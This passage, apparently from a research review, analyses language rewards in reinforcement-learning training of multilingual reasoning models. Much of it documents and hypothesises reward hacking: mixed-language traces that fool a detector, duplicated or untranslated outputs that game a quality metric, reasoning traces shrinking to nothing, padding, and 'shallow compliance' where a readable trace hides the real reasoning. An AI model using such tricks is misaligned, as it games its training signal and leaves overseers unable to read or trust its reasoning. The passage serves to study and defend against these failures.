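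For a weaker model, the same bonus can fail completely. Zhang and colleagues compared a 0.1 bonus modelled on Magistral's with their own gate, leaving out the judge. Because the gate's penalty is ten times the size of the bonus, they also tested the smaller model with an added reward of 0 for the right language and −1 for the wrong one, to match the gate's scale. The results below are averages over the five training languages on MMATH, a multilingual benchmark of mostly competition problems.

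| Model | Language reward | Responses in the target language | Accuracy | Correct and in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Bonus of 0.1 | 0.0% | 46.8% | 0.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Added, on the gate's scale | 39.3% | 44.7% | 17.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Gate | 99.2% | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | Bonus of 0.1 | 76.0% | 56.6% | 43.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | Gate | 99.3% | 55.6% | 55.5% |

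The break-even rule explains the two bonus runs fairly well. With no language reward, the smaller model reasoned in English and got 50.0% right, about 18 points more than in the target languages under the gate. This gap was well over the 11 points needed to make switching worthwhile. For the larger model, the gap was about 10 points, just under the threshold. The larger model responded in the target language 76% of the time on average, but the rate was at least 90% for Japanese, French, Portuguese and Thai and zero for Korean. Before reinforcement learning, it had answered in Korean only 0.6% of the time, so there was very little Korean reasoning to reinforce.

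The rule does not explain the second row. With a penalty of 1 for the wrong language, switching should never raise the reward, yet the model left the target language in 61% of its responses. This is probably because the rule only compares traces within a group, and some groups contain no trace in the target language. In such a group, the added reward gives 0 to a correct English trace and −1 to a wrong one, so training continues to reinforce correct reasoning in English. The gate gives −1 to both, so the model learns nothing from the question. Such groups were probably common early in training, because the model initially gave 24% of its responses in the target language on average, and almost none in Japanese or Korean.

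The starting point also helps to explain why Wang, Liu and colleagues had more success with a 0.1 bonus. They first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on traces in the target languages, after which 59% to 97% of its lines were in the target language. The bonus then kept the model at 90% to 97% on the same benchmark.

However, the smaller model's accuracy was 15 points lower with the gate than with the bonus, because the gate forced it to reason in languages it handled poorly. Adding the judge recovered about four points but made the model less consistent in languages outside the training set, especially Arabic, where the share of responses in the target language fell from 74% to 33%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, the share of responses that were both correct and in the target language was lower than with no judge.

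### Raising the threshold during training

Progressive Code-Switching tries to avoid this loss by changing the language slowly. It starts from a model fine-tuned on English traces with 30% of the lines translated, and sets the threshold at 10%. Every 40 training steps, a program checks the responses that have the right format and a correct answer. If at least 90% of them meet the threshold, the threshold rises by 10 percentage points, up to a maximum of 95%. Reaching the maximum takes nine increases, which is at least 360 of the 600 training steps.

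The increases are necessary under GRPO because, once nearly every correct response meets the threshold, nearly all of them receive 1.1. The language reward cannot separate them again until the threshold rises.

The language bonus also has less effect on difficult problems, since only correct answers receive it. Reasoning in the target language earns a higher average reward only if it is more than 90% as accurate as reasoning in English. If the model solves 30% of problems in English, its accuracy can fall by at most 3 points before English earns the higher reward. With Magistral's bonus, accuracy could fall by 11 points whatever its starting level.

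In practice, the loss was acceptably small. The 8-billion-parameter version of the model averaged about 38% on MMATH across the five target languages, compared with about 40% for a model that received no language reward and so reasoned mostly in English.

### Why a continuous reward did worse

A simpler design would drop the threshold and pay for every additional line in the target language. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested this with a reward of

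$$R = 1 + 0.1 \times \text{line share}$$

for correct answers, leaving the rest unchanged. The divisor trace would earn 1.078. The model moved into the target language quickly, but its accuracy was lower than with the rising threshold throughout training, and only slightly better than with a whole-response bonus.

Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that the continuous reward makes the model switch to the target language before it has learned to reason in it. Each update uses a small batch of problems, and a model that learns to write solutions to those problems in Thai, for example, may still reason poorly in Thai on others. The rising threshold lets the model practise with mixed-language traces first.

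The way GRPO computes advantages may be another reason. As with the word-share reward, a small weight does little to reduce the language reward's effect when responses differ only in language. Suppose all four responses to a question are correct, three with a line share of 30% and one with 40%. The continuous reward gives the fourth response an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, the same as if only the fourth had been correct. The reward therefore pushes the model to use more of the target language from the first training step.

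With a threshold of 10%, 20% or 30%, all four responses earn 1.1 and the question has no effect on training. At 40%, only the fourth earns the bonus, and its advantage is again +1.73. The threshold can thus train the model as strongly as the continuous reward, but only up to the current level. Once the model reaches that level, it learns mostly from differences in correctness until the threshold next rises.

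This is only one comparison, and the continuous reward removed both the all-or-nothing bonus and the gradual schedule. Testing a fixed threshold of 95%, or a continuous reward that stops increasing at the current threshold, would help show which matters more.

Mistral ran a related experiment without a schedule. It rewarded a 24-billion-parameter model for the proportion of tests its programs passed, instead of only for passing them all. After 250 steps, the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench than one trained with the all-or-nothing reward. *Magistral* suggests that partial rewards can encourage incorrect solutions. That explanation cannot apply to the continuous language reward, which went only to correct answers, so the parallel is loose.

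### Starting the model off in the target language

Gates and thresholds work only if the model sometimes writes a trace that satisfies them. *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called LANG. Its reward is 1 if the trace and answer are in the language of the question, the format is right and the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. In a language the model handles badly, all the sampled responses may earn 0, leaving nothing to reinforce.

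LANG therefore gives the model hints. It adds the beginning of a worked solution in the target language to the prompt, and the model continues from there. The solutions come from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini translated them. At training step *t*, the proportion of the solution that the model sees is

$$p_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

where *T* is the step at which the hints end. The model sees the whole solution at first, 85% of it a quarter of the way through, half at the midpoint and 15% at three quarters.

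LANG can also end the hints early. It sorts languages into three groups by how much text is available in them. For each group, it tracks the proportion of questions for which at least one response has a positive advantage. With an all-or-nothing reward, these are the questions that produced both successes and failures. When a running average of this proportion reaches 0.4, the hints stop for that group.

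The hints need to be withdrawn during training. In a pilot, Fan and colleagues gave a model hints of a fixed length throughout training. It earned more reward during training than a model without hints, but did worse in tests, where it had no hints and often repeated itself. The hints also do not replace the language reward. When the researchers removed that reward from LANG, the model drifted into English.

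With the full method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave a correct answer in the right language on 28.6% of MMATH problems, a modest improvement over the 26.3% for GRPO with a language reward but no hints. The timing of the withdrawal seems to matter a great deal. On PolyMath, another multilingual mathematics benchmark, stopping the hints at 0.3 instead of 0.4 lowered the score for high-resource languages from 25.1% to 17.8%, well below the 23.2% without hints. Fan and colleagues write that stopping earlier favours these languages, but their figures show the opposite.

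### Comparing the trace with a Swahili solution

A language detector can recognise Swahili, but it cannot tell whether the Swahili is any good. Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work in Swahili*, tried to reward quality as well. They trained a model called Fikiria on about 2,300 grade-school problems with solutions that GPT-4.1 had translated into Swahili. The reward is

$$R = F\,(0.25\,S + 0.50\,C)$$

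where *F* is a gate for format. It is 1 if the response has the required tags, a minimum length and an equation in the reasoning, and 0 otherwise. *S* is the ChrF++ score, which measures how many short sequences of characters and words the trace shares with the translated solution.

The gate does not include the language term, so a correct answer with English reasoning still earns at least 0.50. A wrong answer in perfect Swahili earns at most 0.25, if *S* runs from 0 to 1. If switching to English lowered *S* by 0.4, it would have to improve accuracy by more than 20 percentage points to raise the average reward.

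Lundin and colleagues chose ChrF++ over a trained quality model because the model being trained may learn to produce text that a trained scorer wrongly rates highly. They also wanted to measure language separately from correctness. In early experiments, a language-identification program's confidence that the traces were in Swahili rose steadily during training, which suggests that ChrF++ encourages the right language.

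But ChrF++ only measures how closely the wording matches the reference. A sound solution that uses a different method scores lower than one that copies the reference's wording, while a wrong number in an otherwise identical sentence barely lowers the score. The score also covers only the text inside the reasoning tags. Qwen3, the model family that Fikiria is based on, can produce a separate block of thinking first, often partly in English. The researchers turned this feature off because it conflicted with their output format, and also to improve the model's Swahili and save computation.

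It is unclear how much ChrF++ contributed to Fikiria's results, because Lundin and colleagues did not train a version without it. In a blind comparison, two Swahili-speaking co-authors preferred GPT-4o's solutions overall. They cited better Swahili in 12 of the 22 cases where they preferred Fikiria's, but mostly chose GPT-4o's for clearer explanations or better reasoning. One would expect this pattern from a reward for wording, although the sample was small and the two co-authors agreed only 41% of the time.

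## How a model can satisfy a language reward without reasoning readably

A language reward reinforces any trace that its detector accepts, whether or not a person could read it. An accepted trace may still mix languages, or it may be fluent and entirely in the target language but have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Researchers have documented the first problem in some detail, but the evidence about the second is mostly indirect.

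### A mixed trace that passed as Thai

Wang, Liu and colleagues retrained M-Thinker, whose reward uses language as a gate, to compare it with Progressive Code-Switching. One of their test questions, written in Thai, concerns the probability that the reciprocal of a randomly chosen odd number below 2010 is a terminating decimal. This is true only for powers of 5, which make up five of the 1,005 candidates (1, 5, 25, 125 and 625), so the probability is 1/201. The question asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 202.

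M-Thinker gave the right answer, but few people could follow its trace. One step starts with the Thai for "condition", continues with the Chinese for "must" and ends with the English "factors into" and a formula. A few Korean words also appear. Yet when Wang, Liu and colleagues ran langdetect on the response, it detected only Thai, with a probability above 99.9999%.

That probability is langdetect's confidence in the best label, not the share of the text in that language. langdetect computes it by comparing how likely the text's short character sequences are in each language.

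For example, suppose a simple detector chooses between Thai and English based on 100 sequences. Sixty are twice as likely in Thai and 40 are twice as likely in English. The English sequences cancel out 40 of the Thai ones, and the remaining 20 favour Thai by 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. The detector would assign Thai a probability of 99.9999%, although 40% of the sequences were more likely in English.

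M-Thinker's gate, which Zhang and colleagues designed to accept only one language, gives no protection when the detector overlooks the others.

### Why the same check worked better in a simpler reward

Wang, Liu and colleagues also trained a model with a whole-response check and a bonus of 0.1, but no judge, and found the check largely effective. They attribute M-Thinker's problem to its judge, which compares the mathematics with an English trace but does not check the language. M-Thinker could raise its score from the judge by relying on its stronger English and Chinese, as long as it included enough Thai to pass langdetect.

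Suppose two correct traces both pass as Thai. One is entirely in Thai and matches half of the key results in the English trace, while the other mixes languages and matches all of them. M-Thinker's reward is 1.5 for the Thai trace and 2 for the mixed one. If these are the only two responses in the group, their advantages are −1 and +1. With the simple bonus, both traces get 1.1, so training favors neither.

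The simple bonus can still reinforce language mixing if mixed-language traces are correct more often. The table shows percentages, estimated from the published scores, of correct responses on MMATH, the multilingual mathematics benchmark, that mixed languages. A response counts as mixed if fewer than 90% of its lines were in the target language.

| Language | Simple bonus, 4 billion parameters | M-Thinker, 4 billion | Simple bonus, 8 billion | M-Thinker, 8 billion |
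|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 50% | 72% | 12% | 20% |
| Portuguese | 24% | 35% | 6% | 12% |
| Japanese | 14% | 18% | 0% | 4% |
| Korean | 30% | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Thai | 4% | 26% | 1% | 10% |

The results for the larger models fit the explanation well, since M-Thinker did worse than the simple bonus in all five languages. The results for the smaller models fit less well. M-Thinker did better than the simple bonus in Korean, and half of the correct French responses from the model trained with the simple bonus fell short. "Largely effective" is therefore fair for Thai but generous for French. Wang, Liu and colleagues also did not train M-Thinker without its judge, which would have tested their explanation directly.

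How poorly M-Thinker scores depends on what proportion of lines must be in the target language for a correct response to count. Wang, Liu and colleagues varied this proportion. These are the averages for the 8-billion-parameter models.

| Lines required in the target language | Simple bonus | M-Thinker | Progressive Code-Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 31.6% | 38.2% | 37.9% |
| 90% | 30.2% | 34.0% | 37.1% |
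| 95% | 27.2% | 22.9% | 34.3% |

M-Thinker scores highest at the most lenient threshold and lowest at the strictest. Two in five of its correct responses that passed at 80% failed at 95%. Many of them must therefore have contained a modest but regular amount of another language.

*AdaMame* (2026), which describes another method for training multilingual reasoning, found similar behaviour in 1.5-billion-parameter versions of M-Thinker. A different detector, Lingua, detected more than one language in 57% of the original model's traces, 70% after M-Thinker's first round of training and 82% after the second.

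The comparison with the original model needs care because a model that often ignores the user's language can still have a low mixing rate. For example, a trace that answers a Thai question entirely in English contains no switch. Even a single English term also counts as mixing. Still, the figures show that passing M-Thinker's gate is very different from writing in one language.

### English packed into long lines

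Checking each line separately would have exposed much of the mixing in the Thai trace, but a model can still score well on the share of Thai lines by putting its English in a few long lines. If a trace has nine Thai lines of 10 words each and one English line of 210 words, 90% of its lines are Thai but only 30% of its words are.

Wang, Liu and colleagues looked for this in the longest line of each response and found little sign of it (see the discussion of Progressive Code-Switching). langdetect assigned nearly all of these lines to the target language, but that is weak evidence against mixing within a line, because langdetect had also accepted the mixed Thai trace. Better evidence comes from the second model they used, DeepSeek-V3, which rarely found more than one language in a line. The audit would still miss a model that spread its English over several medium-length lines. Comparing each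 response's line share with its word share could catch this.

### Wrong-language output in translation

Translation provides more examples of the same weakness, some more extreme. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models to translate among about 100 languages. They scored translations with MetricX, a program that estimates quality by comparing a translation with the original. Before training, LLaMAX used the wrong language in 7.67% of its translations. Training on the quality score alone raised this to 92.43%, because MetricX could not detect whether a translation was in the requested language.

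The researchers then used GlotLID, a detector that covers more than 1,600 languages, to give any translation in the wrong language the lowest possible quality score. The error rate fell to 3.96%.

Models also exploited MetricX in ways other than writing in the wrong language. Some paraphrased the original sentence instead of translating it. A very small Qwen model learned to write every translation twice. MetricX can also compare a translation with a human translator's reference, and it treated the second copy as a perfectly matching reference.

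Liu, Ouyang and colleagues also rewarded translations whose words could be matched with words in the original, to discourage omissions and additions. Because a word copied from the original matches itself well, this reward could encourage the model to leave words untranslated. GlotLID alone struggled to recognise the resulting mix of languages.

The solution was to use MaskLID, a program that finds the foreign segments in a mixed text, and leave those segments out of the matching score. Suppose a model copies three words from a ten-word sentence and translates the other seven correctly. If all ten words count as matches, the matching score is 1. Without the copied words, it is 0.82, because three words in the original no longer have a counterpart. The matching score has a weight of 20, so copying lowers the reward by about 3.5 points. For comparison, the quality score ranges from −25 to 0.

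Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, describe a related failure at Gnani.AI, an Indian company. In an unreleased experiment, they rewarded a model for responses that a judge considered helpful and for using a consistent script. When they later asked the model to translate from Indian languages into English, it often copied the original text instead of translating it. The share of its output in the Latin alphabet had fallen from 98.6% to 24.5%.

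In each of these cases, the model could earn more reward by using the wrong language because one component of the reward ignored language. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, anticipated this problem when they trained a model on Tibetan tasks. Their main reward compared the meaning of the output with that of a reference text, so mixed-language output could score well. They therefore added a script check that gives 1 to consistent text and 0 to mixed text.

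The language check is one term in a sum, although it is described as a hard constraint. Similarity of meaning has a weight of 1.5 and language a weight of 1, so a mixed-language output with the right meaning can still earn 1.5 of the maximum 2.5 points, whereas a hard constraint would give it zero.

### Words in an unexpected script

A script counter can misidentify the language of a text even when it classifies every character correctly. The experiments on Ukrainian, for example, distinguished Ukrainian words from English ones by their alphabet. A model could have written "Діс намбер із дивізібл бай фор", which is "This number is divisible by four" spelled in Cyrillic. The counter would have classified all six words as Ukrainian, although someone who read only Ukrainian would not have understood the sentence.

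This trick appears to be hypothetical, as there seem to be no published cases of a language reward producing it. GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that already occurs, and models rarely spell whole English sentences in Cyrillic. Technical terms borrowed from English are a more likely starting point, because models already use them. If spelling these terms in the target script earned more reward, models could start spelling other English words that way too.

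Research on the inner layers of language models suggests that they could learn to satisfy a language reward without reasoning readably. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which word fragments the model would produce at that point. When models translated into languages such as Hindi or Georgian, fragments of the translated word often appeared in Latin letters in later layers before the native script did. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) found the same pattern when models spelled Malayalam and Greek words in other scripts, including Cyrillic and Devanagari, the script of Hindi.

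The choice of script therefore seems to come fairly late, after the model has worked out much of the word's spelling. Neither study involved long reasoning or a language reward, so they show only that the ability exists.

A language reward can also wrongly penalize readable reasoning. "Is sankhya ko chaar se bhaag dijiye" is Hindi for "Divide this number by four", written in Latin letters. Many Hindi speakers could read it easily, but a counter that looks for Devanagari would give it 0 out of 7. This follows from the counting rule, though how often it affects real training runs is unclear.

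One practical argument for the penalty is that a model with a fixed token limit would have less room to reason if it used the Latin alphabet. Raj and colleagues found that eight Indian languages needed 1.84 times as many tokens on average in Latin letters as in their own scripts, and the figure for Tamil was 2.58. But their tokenizer was designed for the native scripts, so the gap may be different for other models.

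Their own language reward, from another unreleased experiment, measures the share of words in the target script and uses a language detector to distinguish languages written in the same script, such as Hindi and Marathi. The detector may still fail on English spelled in Devanagari. If its only labels for Devanagari text are languages normally written in that script, it will label the English as one of them.

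The reward also has to depend on the prompt. When Raj and colleagues rewarded only Indian scripts, the model began to answer English questions in those scripts. To prevent this, they set aside 1,509 English prompts from the existing training tasks, about 10% of the total, and rewarded the Latin alphabet on those prompts instead.

### Padding, formulas and very short traces

A model can raise its score on any reward based on a proportion by writing less in the wrong language or more in the right one. If the target language is French, a trace with 20 English words and 20 French ones has a word share of 50%. Adding 60 French words of empty commentary, such as remarks about the need to think carefully, raises this to 80%. The English steps are still there, and the trace is longer and more tedious to read.

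The same approach works when the reward measures the share of lines in the target language. In the French trace about the divisors of 36, seven of the nine countable lines were French. Another 31 short French lines would bring the share to 38 out of 40, or 95%, which is the highest threshold in Progressive Code-Switching. That method's repetition check mainly detects text that occurs at least 20 times, so two filler phrases, used 15 and 16 times to make up the 31 lines, could avoid it.

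Padding to raise a language score is hypothetical. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues saw models add redundant content to translations, but this happened because the quality score did not penalise it.

Foreign words can also appear in formulas. Developers usually remove mathematics before running a detector, because 3 × 3 = 9 is not in any particular language, but this also removes any ordinary words inside the formulas. M-Thinker's Thai trace, for example, includes a fraction with the English phrases "number of favorable" on top and "total number" underneath. A single trace cannot show that the reward encouraged this, and the same trace had plenty of English outside its formulas.

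Code raises the same hypothetical problem. Magistral's language check removes code as well as formulas, so a model could put an explanation such as "try every divisor and stop at the first failure" in an English comment without affecting its language score.

A model could also move its reasoning to a part of the response that the reward does not check. Raj and colleagues scored only the language of the final answer, because they considered English reasoning acceptable if the user received an answer in the right language. A high score on their reward therefore provides no evidence about the trace. The Swahili model Fikiria would have had a similar gap, but its developers turned off the separate thinking block that the reward did not cover. M-Thinker and Magistral avoid this gap by checking both the trace and the answer.

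A model can also satisfy a language reward by writing almost nothing. The trace "C'est évident" ("It's obvious") is entirely in French but doesn't explain the answer. On questions the model always answers correctly, a trace like this still gets the full correctness reward. It also has few words that could be in the wrong language, so a reward based on the share of words in French would tend to favour it over a longer trace with one English term.

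In one documented case, a length reward, not a language reward, caused the reasoning trace to disappear. Raj and colleagues used a helpfulness judge that could not see the reasoning, and gave a bonus to the response with the shortest reasoning. The average reasoning length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's scores improved.

They then tried rewarding traces close to a target length, but reasoning still became 60% shorter and the model lost more than 25 points on AIME mathematics problems. The loss suggests that a reward for correct answers would limit the shortening on difficult questions. It would do much less to limit it on easy ones.

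### When a readable trace does not carry the reasoning

A model that avoids all these tricks and writes a clear, complete solution in Thai could still be showing shallow compliance, which means it meets the language requirement but reaches its answer through reasoning that the trace doesn't show. For example, it might settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification. A language detector would not reveal this, because the justification would be in Thai.

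One way to investigate is to change a trace and see whether the answer changes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages. They supplied the opening words of each trace to make the model reason in the language of the question. They then changed a number in the trace's last sentence and counted how often the model gave that wrong number as its answer. The table shows the results for four models, three of them trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

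| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56% | 57% | 71% | 59% | 53% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12% | 43% | 59% | 61% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 24% | 26% | 7% | 56% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely on their traces more in other languages than in English. The difference is clear for the 32-billion-parameter R1 model, but the 7-billion-parameter one shows hardly any, and the largest model was least affected in Chinese.

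A wrong number in a Thai or Swahili trace often changed the answer, which is evidence against shallow compliance. If the model had not been using the trace, the wrong number should have had little effect. But the test covers only the last step. A model could work out the result without using the trace, write it in the final sentence and then copy it from there into the answer. Such a model would also copy a wrong number, even though it had not used the earlier steps.

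The opposite result is also ambiguous. Qwen3-32B almost never adopted the wrong number, but that doesn't show that it ignored its traces. When Zhao and colleagues removed the last third of each trace, its accuracy fell by 72% to 89% in relative terms, depending on the language. They suspect the model had seen the test questions during training. Memorised answers would explain why it didn't adopt the wrong number, but not why its accuracy fell so far without the end of the trace. Perhaps the correct result usually appears more than once near the end, so the model can recover from one wrong copy but not from losing them all.

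Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence that the content of a trace matters. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B questions in one language with traces written for the same questions in another. The model answered 86% of the English questions correctly with English traces, but only 33% with Swahili traces. Translating the Swahili traces into English raised this only to 35%, so the main problem was the reasoning, not the language. Chinese traces, by contrast, raised accuracy on Telugu questions from 38% to 87%.

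Here the model had to answer immediately from a trace that it had not written for that question. The experiment shows that a trace can determine the answer, but not how the model produced the trace. Zhao and colleagues also controlled the language with opening words rather than a reward. A model trained to satisfy a detector might depend less on its traces.

Other evidence comes from models' internal representations. Wang, Liu and colleagues used a score called MEXA to measure how closely each layer's representation of other languages matched its representation of English. In the middle layers, their Progressive Code-Switching model scored about as high as a model trained only for correctness, which reasoned mostly in English, and higher than the model trained with a whole-response bonus. In the upper layers, where models turn ideas into the words of a language, it scored lowest of all. The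 researchers conclude that it kept an English-like way of reasoning while writing in the target language.

Dividing by four is the same operation in every language, and a model may represent it in much the same way whichever language it is using. Saji and colleagues found that models represented the meaning of a word similarly whether they read it in its native script or in Latin letters. Similar representations therefore need not mean that the model reasons in English and translates the result. A similarity score also cannot show whether a complete line of English reasoning existed before the model began to write in Thai.

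An answer that changes when the trace is changed also doesn't rule out translation. A model could work out one step in an English-like form, write it in Thai and then use the Thai text to work out the next step. The trace would be a translation, but it would also carry the reasoning, because each step would depend on the text before it. A reader checking the solution would have little reason to object. It would be more troubling if the answer depended on steps that never appear in the trace, and a high similarity to English is almost no evidence either way.

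### Defences and their gaps

The simplest defence is to measure language in more than one way. *AdaMame* measures consistency with the harmonic mean of a line-level and a word-level pass rate, which stays low if either rate is low. The trace with one very long English line has a 90% line share and a 30% word share, so its harmonic mean is 45%. The word-level rate requires identifying the language of single words, which is difficult, especially when two languages share an alphabet. Neither measure counts English inside formulas if the developer removes the formulas first.

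A script check is more reliable, but adding one to the reward does not guarantee that the model will comply. *Reinforcement Learning for Data-Efficient Code-Switched ASR* (2026) used one for speech recognition, and the reward reduced output in an unrelated script from 18.6% to 11.0% on one collection of recordings. Mixing may be easier to control in a reasoning trace, where the model chooses its own words instead of transcribing someone else's, but this result is a reason not to assume that the problem is solved.

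Developers can also prevent other parts of the reward from favoring mixed language. With M-Thinker, for instance, they could remove foreign segments before sending the trace to the judge, much as Liu, Ouyang and colleagues did with their matching score, so that English and Chinese steps would add nothing to the judge's score. The segments would have to be identified accurately, because a mistake could remove valid reasoning and lower the score of a good trace.

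It makes sense to test the finished model with a different detector from the one used in training, with any reward. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues report that the share of LLaMAX's translations into Swahili that were in the right language rose from 83% to nearly 100%. But GlotLID supplied both the training signal and this measurement, so any mixing it missed would not show up in the result. Filtering traces with the training detector has the same drawback.

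Human readers can catch what a detector misses, as they did when they read M-Thinker's Japanese, Korean and Thai responses for Zhang and colleagues. They can also recognise padding and English spelled in another script. But reading long traces takes a lot of work, and the samples are usually small. Zhang and colleagues' readers saw only 20 questions per language, which is enough to reveal a common problem but not a rare one.

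Length rules can stop traces from disappearing. After their earlier attempts failed, Raj and colleagues penalised reasoning only when it exceeded a generous limit, which removed the incentive to make short traces even shorter. Fikiria's reward required a minimum length and an equation, but a model can easily meet the minimum with padding, and the equation may have nothing to do with the solution.

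None of these measures can detect shallow compliance. To detect it, developers could change an intermediate step and check whether the later steps and the answer change accordingly, which is more informative than changing only the last number. Using this test as a reward would be risky because a model would score better by repeating a mistake than by noticing and correcting it. Training could therefore make the traces more influential but the answers less reliable.

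## Fine-tuning on readable traces before reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning acts earlier than a language reward, which can only score a trace once the model has written it. The developer collects readable traces and trains the model to imitate them, so that it already tends to reason in the right language when reinforcement learning begins. DeepSeek-AI calls this a cold start. Fine-tuning is very good at creating this habit, but it is much less certain that the habit survives reinforcement learning, and two experiments published in 2026 gave opposite results on this.

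### How DeepSeek-AI prepared its examples

*DeepSeek-R1* explains how DeepSeek-AI turned some of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces into training examples:

1. The company gathered thousands of reasoning prompts and sampled several DeepSeek-R1-Zero traces for each, at a temperature of 1.0 to get some variety.
2. It kept only traces with a correct final answer and a readable format. A program for symbolic mathematics compared the answers, and simple rules rejected traces that repeated themselves or mixed languages.
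3. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a natural, conversational style.
4. DeepSeek-V3 used these as examples to rewrite more traces. Its instructions included "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question." It also wrote a short worked solution to follow each trace, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero had given only a final answer.
5. Annotators checked everything that DeepSeek-V3 had written.

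Translation can still be useful after the mixed traces are removed. Some of the remaining traces may be entirely in English even though the question is in Chinese, and the rules presumably missed some stray words.

DeepSeek-AI then went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and trained it on the examples two or three times over, with 128 examples per update. If there were 5,000 examples, this would have taken at most about 120 updates. The cold start alone still raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from the base model's 15.6% to 59.0%, though this was well below DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 77.9%. The company attributes the shortfall to the small number of examples, and the first round of reinforcement learning closed most of the gap.

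The cold start did not end language mixing. DeepSeek-AI tested its language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the same cold-start data, and the model's language consistency still declined without the reward. DeepSeek-AI also saw frequent mixing during the second round of reinforcement learning, especially with prompts in several languages. The model in that round had already learned from about 600,000 more traces, which the company had filtered to exclude mixing.

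### What fine-tuning changes and what it leaves alone

Fine-tuning changes which traces the model samples at the start of reinforcement learning. The reward stays the same, so a mixed-language trace with the right answer still scores as high as a readable one.

If fine-tuning cuts the share of mixed traces from 25% to 0.5%, the chance that at least one of 16 traces for a question mixes languages falls from 99% to 8%. GRPO then has no mixed trace to reinforce for the other 92% of questions.

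Suppose that mixed traces are correct slightly more often, and that each update multiplies the odds of mixing by 1.01. Starting from 25%, mixing would reach half of all traces after about 110 updates. Starting from 0.5%, it would take about 530, so fine-tuning would delay the spread but not prevent it.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a more general version of this problem. They treat a fine-tuned model as a mixture of fixed habits and assume that reinforcement learning changes only how often the model uses each one. Let habit *i* have probability *w*ᵢ, proportional to *e* raised to the power ηᵢ, and average reward *r*ᵢ. Training then changes ηᵢ at the rate

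$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

where *r̄* is the average reward over all the habits. Habits that earn less than the best one eventually disappear. If two habits tie for the highest reward, the more common one pulls further ahead, because its η grows in proportion to its probability. This requires some worse habit in the mixture to keep the average below the maximum.

A model fine-tuned to reason in the target language should keep doing so during reinforcement learning if this is at least as accurate as reasoning in other languages. If reasoning in English is more accurate and the model still sometimes does it, the model should eventually reason mostly in English.

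Barzdukas and colleagues also tried this with real models, fine-tuning them on two artificial habits. One was to reason in English, answer questions labeled A correctly, and refuse questions labeled B. The other was to reason in Chinese and do the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions with either label then made the model worse at questions with the other, as one would expect if training had selected the language that came with correct answers. However, the refusals made the difference in reward between the two languages far larger than it would normally be.

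### A Greek habit that survived

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, taught four open models to reason in Greek. They translated questions from public English datasets, had commercial models solve them from scratch in Greek, and kept the traces that reached the right answer. These make up most of their corpus of about 59,000 Greek traces. For the models they released in August 2026, they also included English versions of the questions with English traces, so that the models would learn to match the language of the question.

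A trace counted as Greek if at least 90% of its letters were Greek, ignoring code and formulas. Before fine-tuning, none of 1,000 traces for Greek questions met this standard. Most mixed English sentences with Greek material from the question. After fine-tuning, 97.4% to 98.1% of traces were in Greek, depending on the model.

The habit of reasoning in Greek was also very stable. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, the median trace was entirely in Greek each time, but accuracy ranged from 68.7% to 76.4%. That spread makes it hard to judge how much fine-tuning reduced accuracy. The Qwen model's score on their Greek benchmark fell from 80.6% to 73.7% after fine-tuning, but the seed alone could produce a difference of that size.

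The Qwen model was then trained with GRPO. The reward depended on correct answers, the requested answer format and finishing within the token limit, but not on language. The share of traces in Greek rose from 97.98% to 98.22%, or about a dozen more traces out of 5,156. A control run with random rewards ended at 98.06%.

This is good evidence that the model kept writing in Greek letters, but weaker evidence that the traces stayed readable, since nobody systematically read them to see whether a Greek speaker could follow the reasoning. An automated judge did find that the models' Greek grammar improved or stayed about the same after fine-tuning, on fewer than 60 test items per model.

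### A similar habit that vanished

Wang, Liu and colleagues ran a comparable experiment as a baseline for Progressive Code-Switching. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on traces that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had written in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai, along with a much larger set in English. They then trained the models with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. The table shows the share of lines in the target language on MMATH.

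| Language | 4 billion parameters, before GRPO | 4 billion, after | 8 billion, before | 8 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 79.2% | 3.1% | 83.1% | 6.5% |
| Portuguese | 58.8% | 1.8% | 70.5% | 9.0% |
| Japanese | 96.6% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 3.7% |
| Korean | 90.2% | 0.1% | 92.5% | 10.1% |
| Thai | 89.6% | 0.2% | 99.4% | 7.1% |

A strong habit at the start gave no protection. Japanese had nearly the highest share of all before reinforcement learning and the lowest afterwards.

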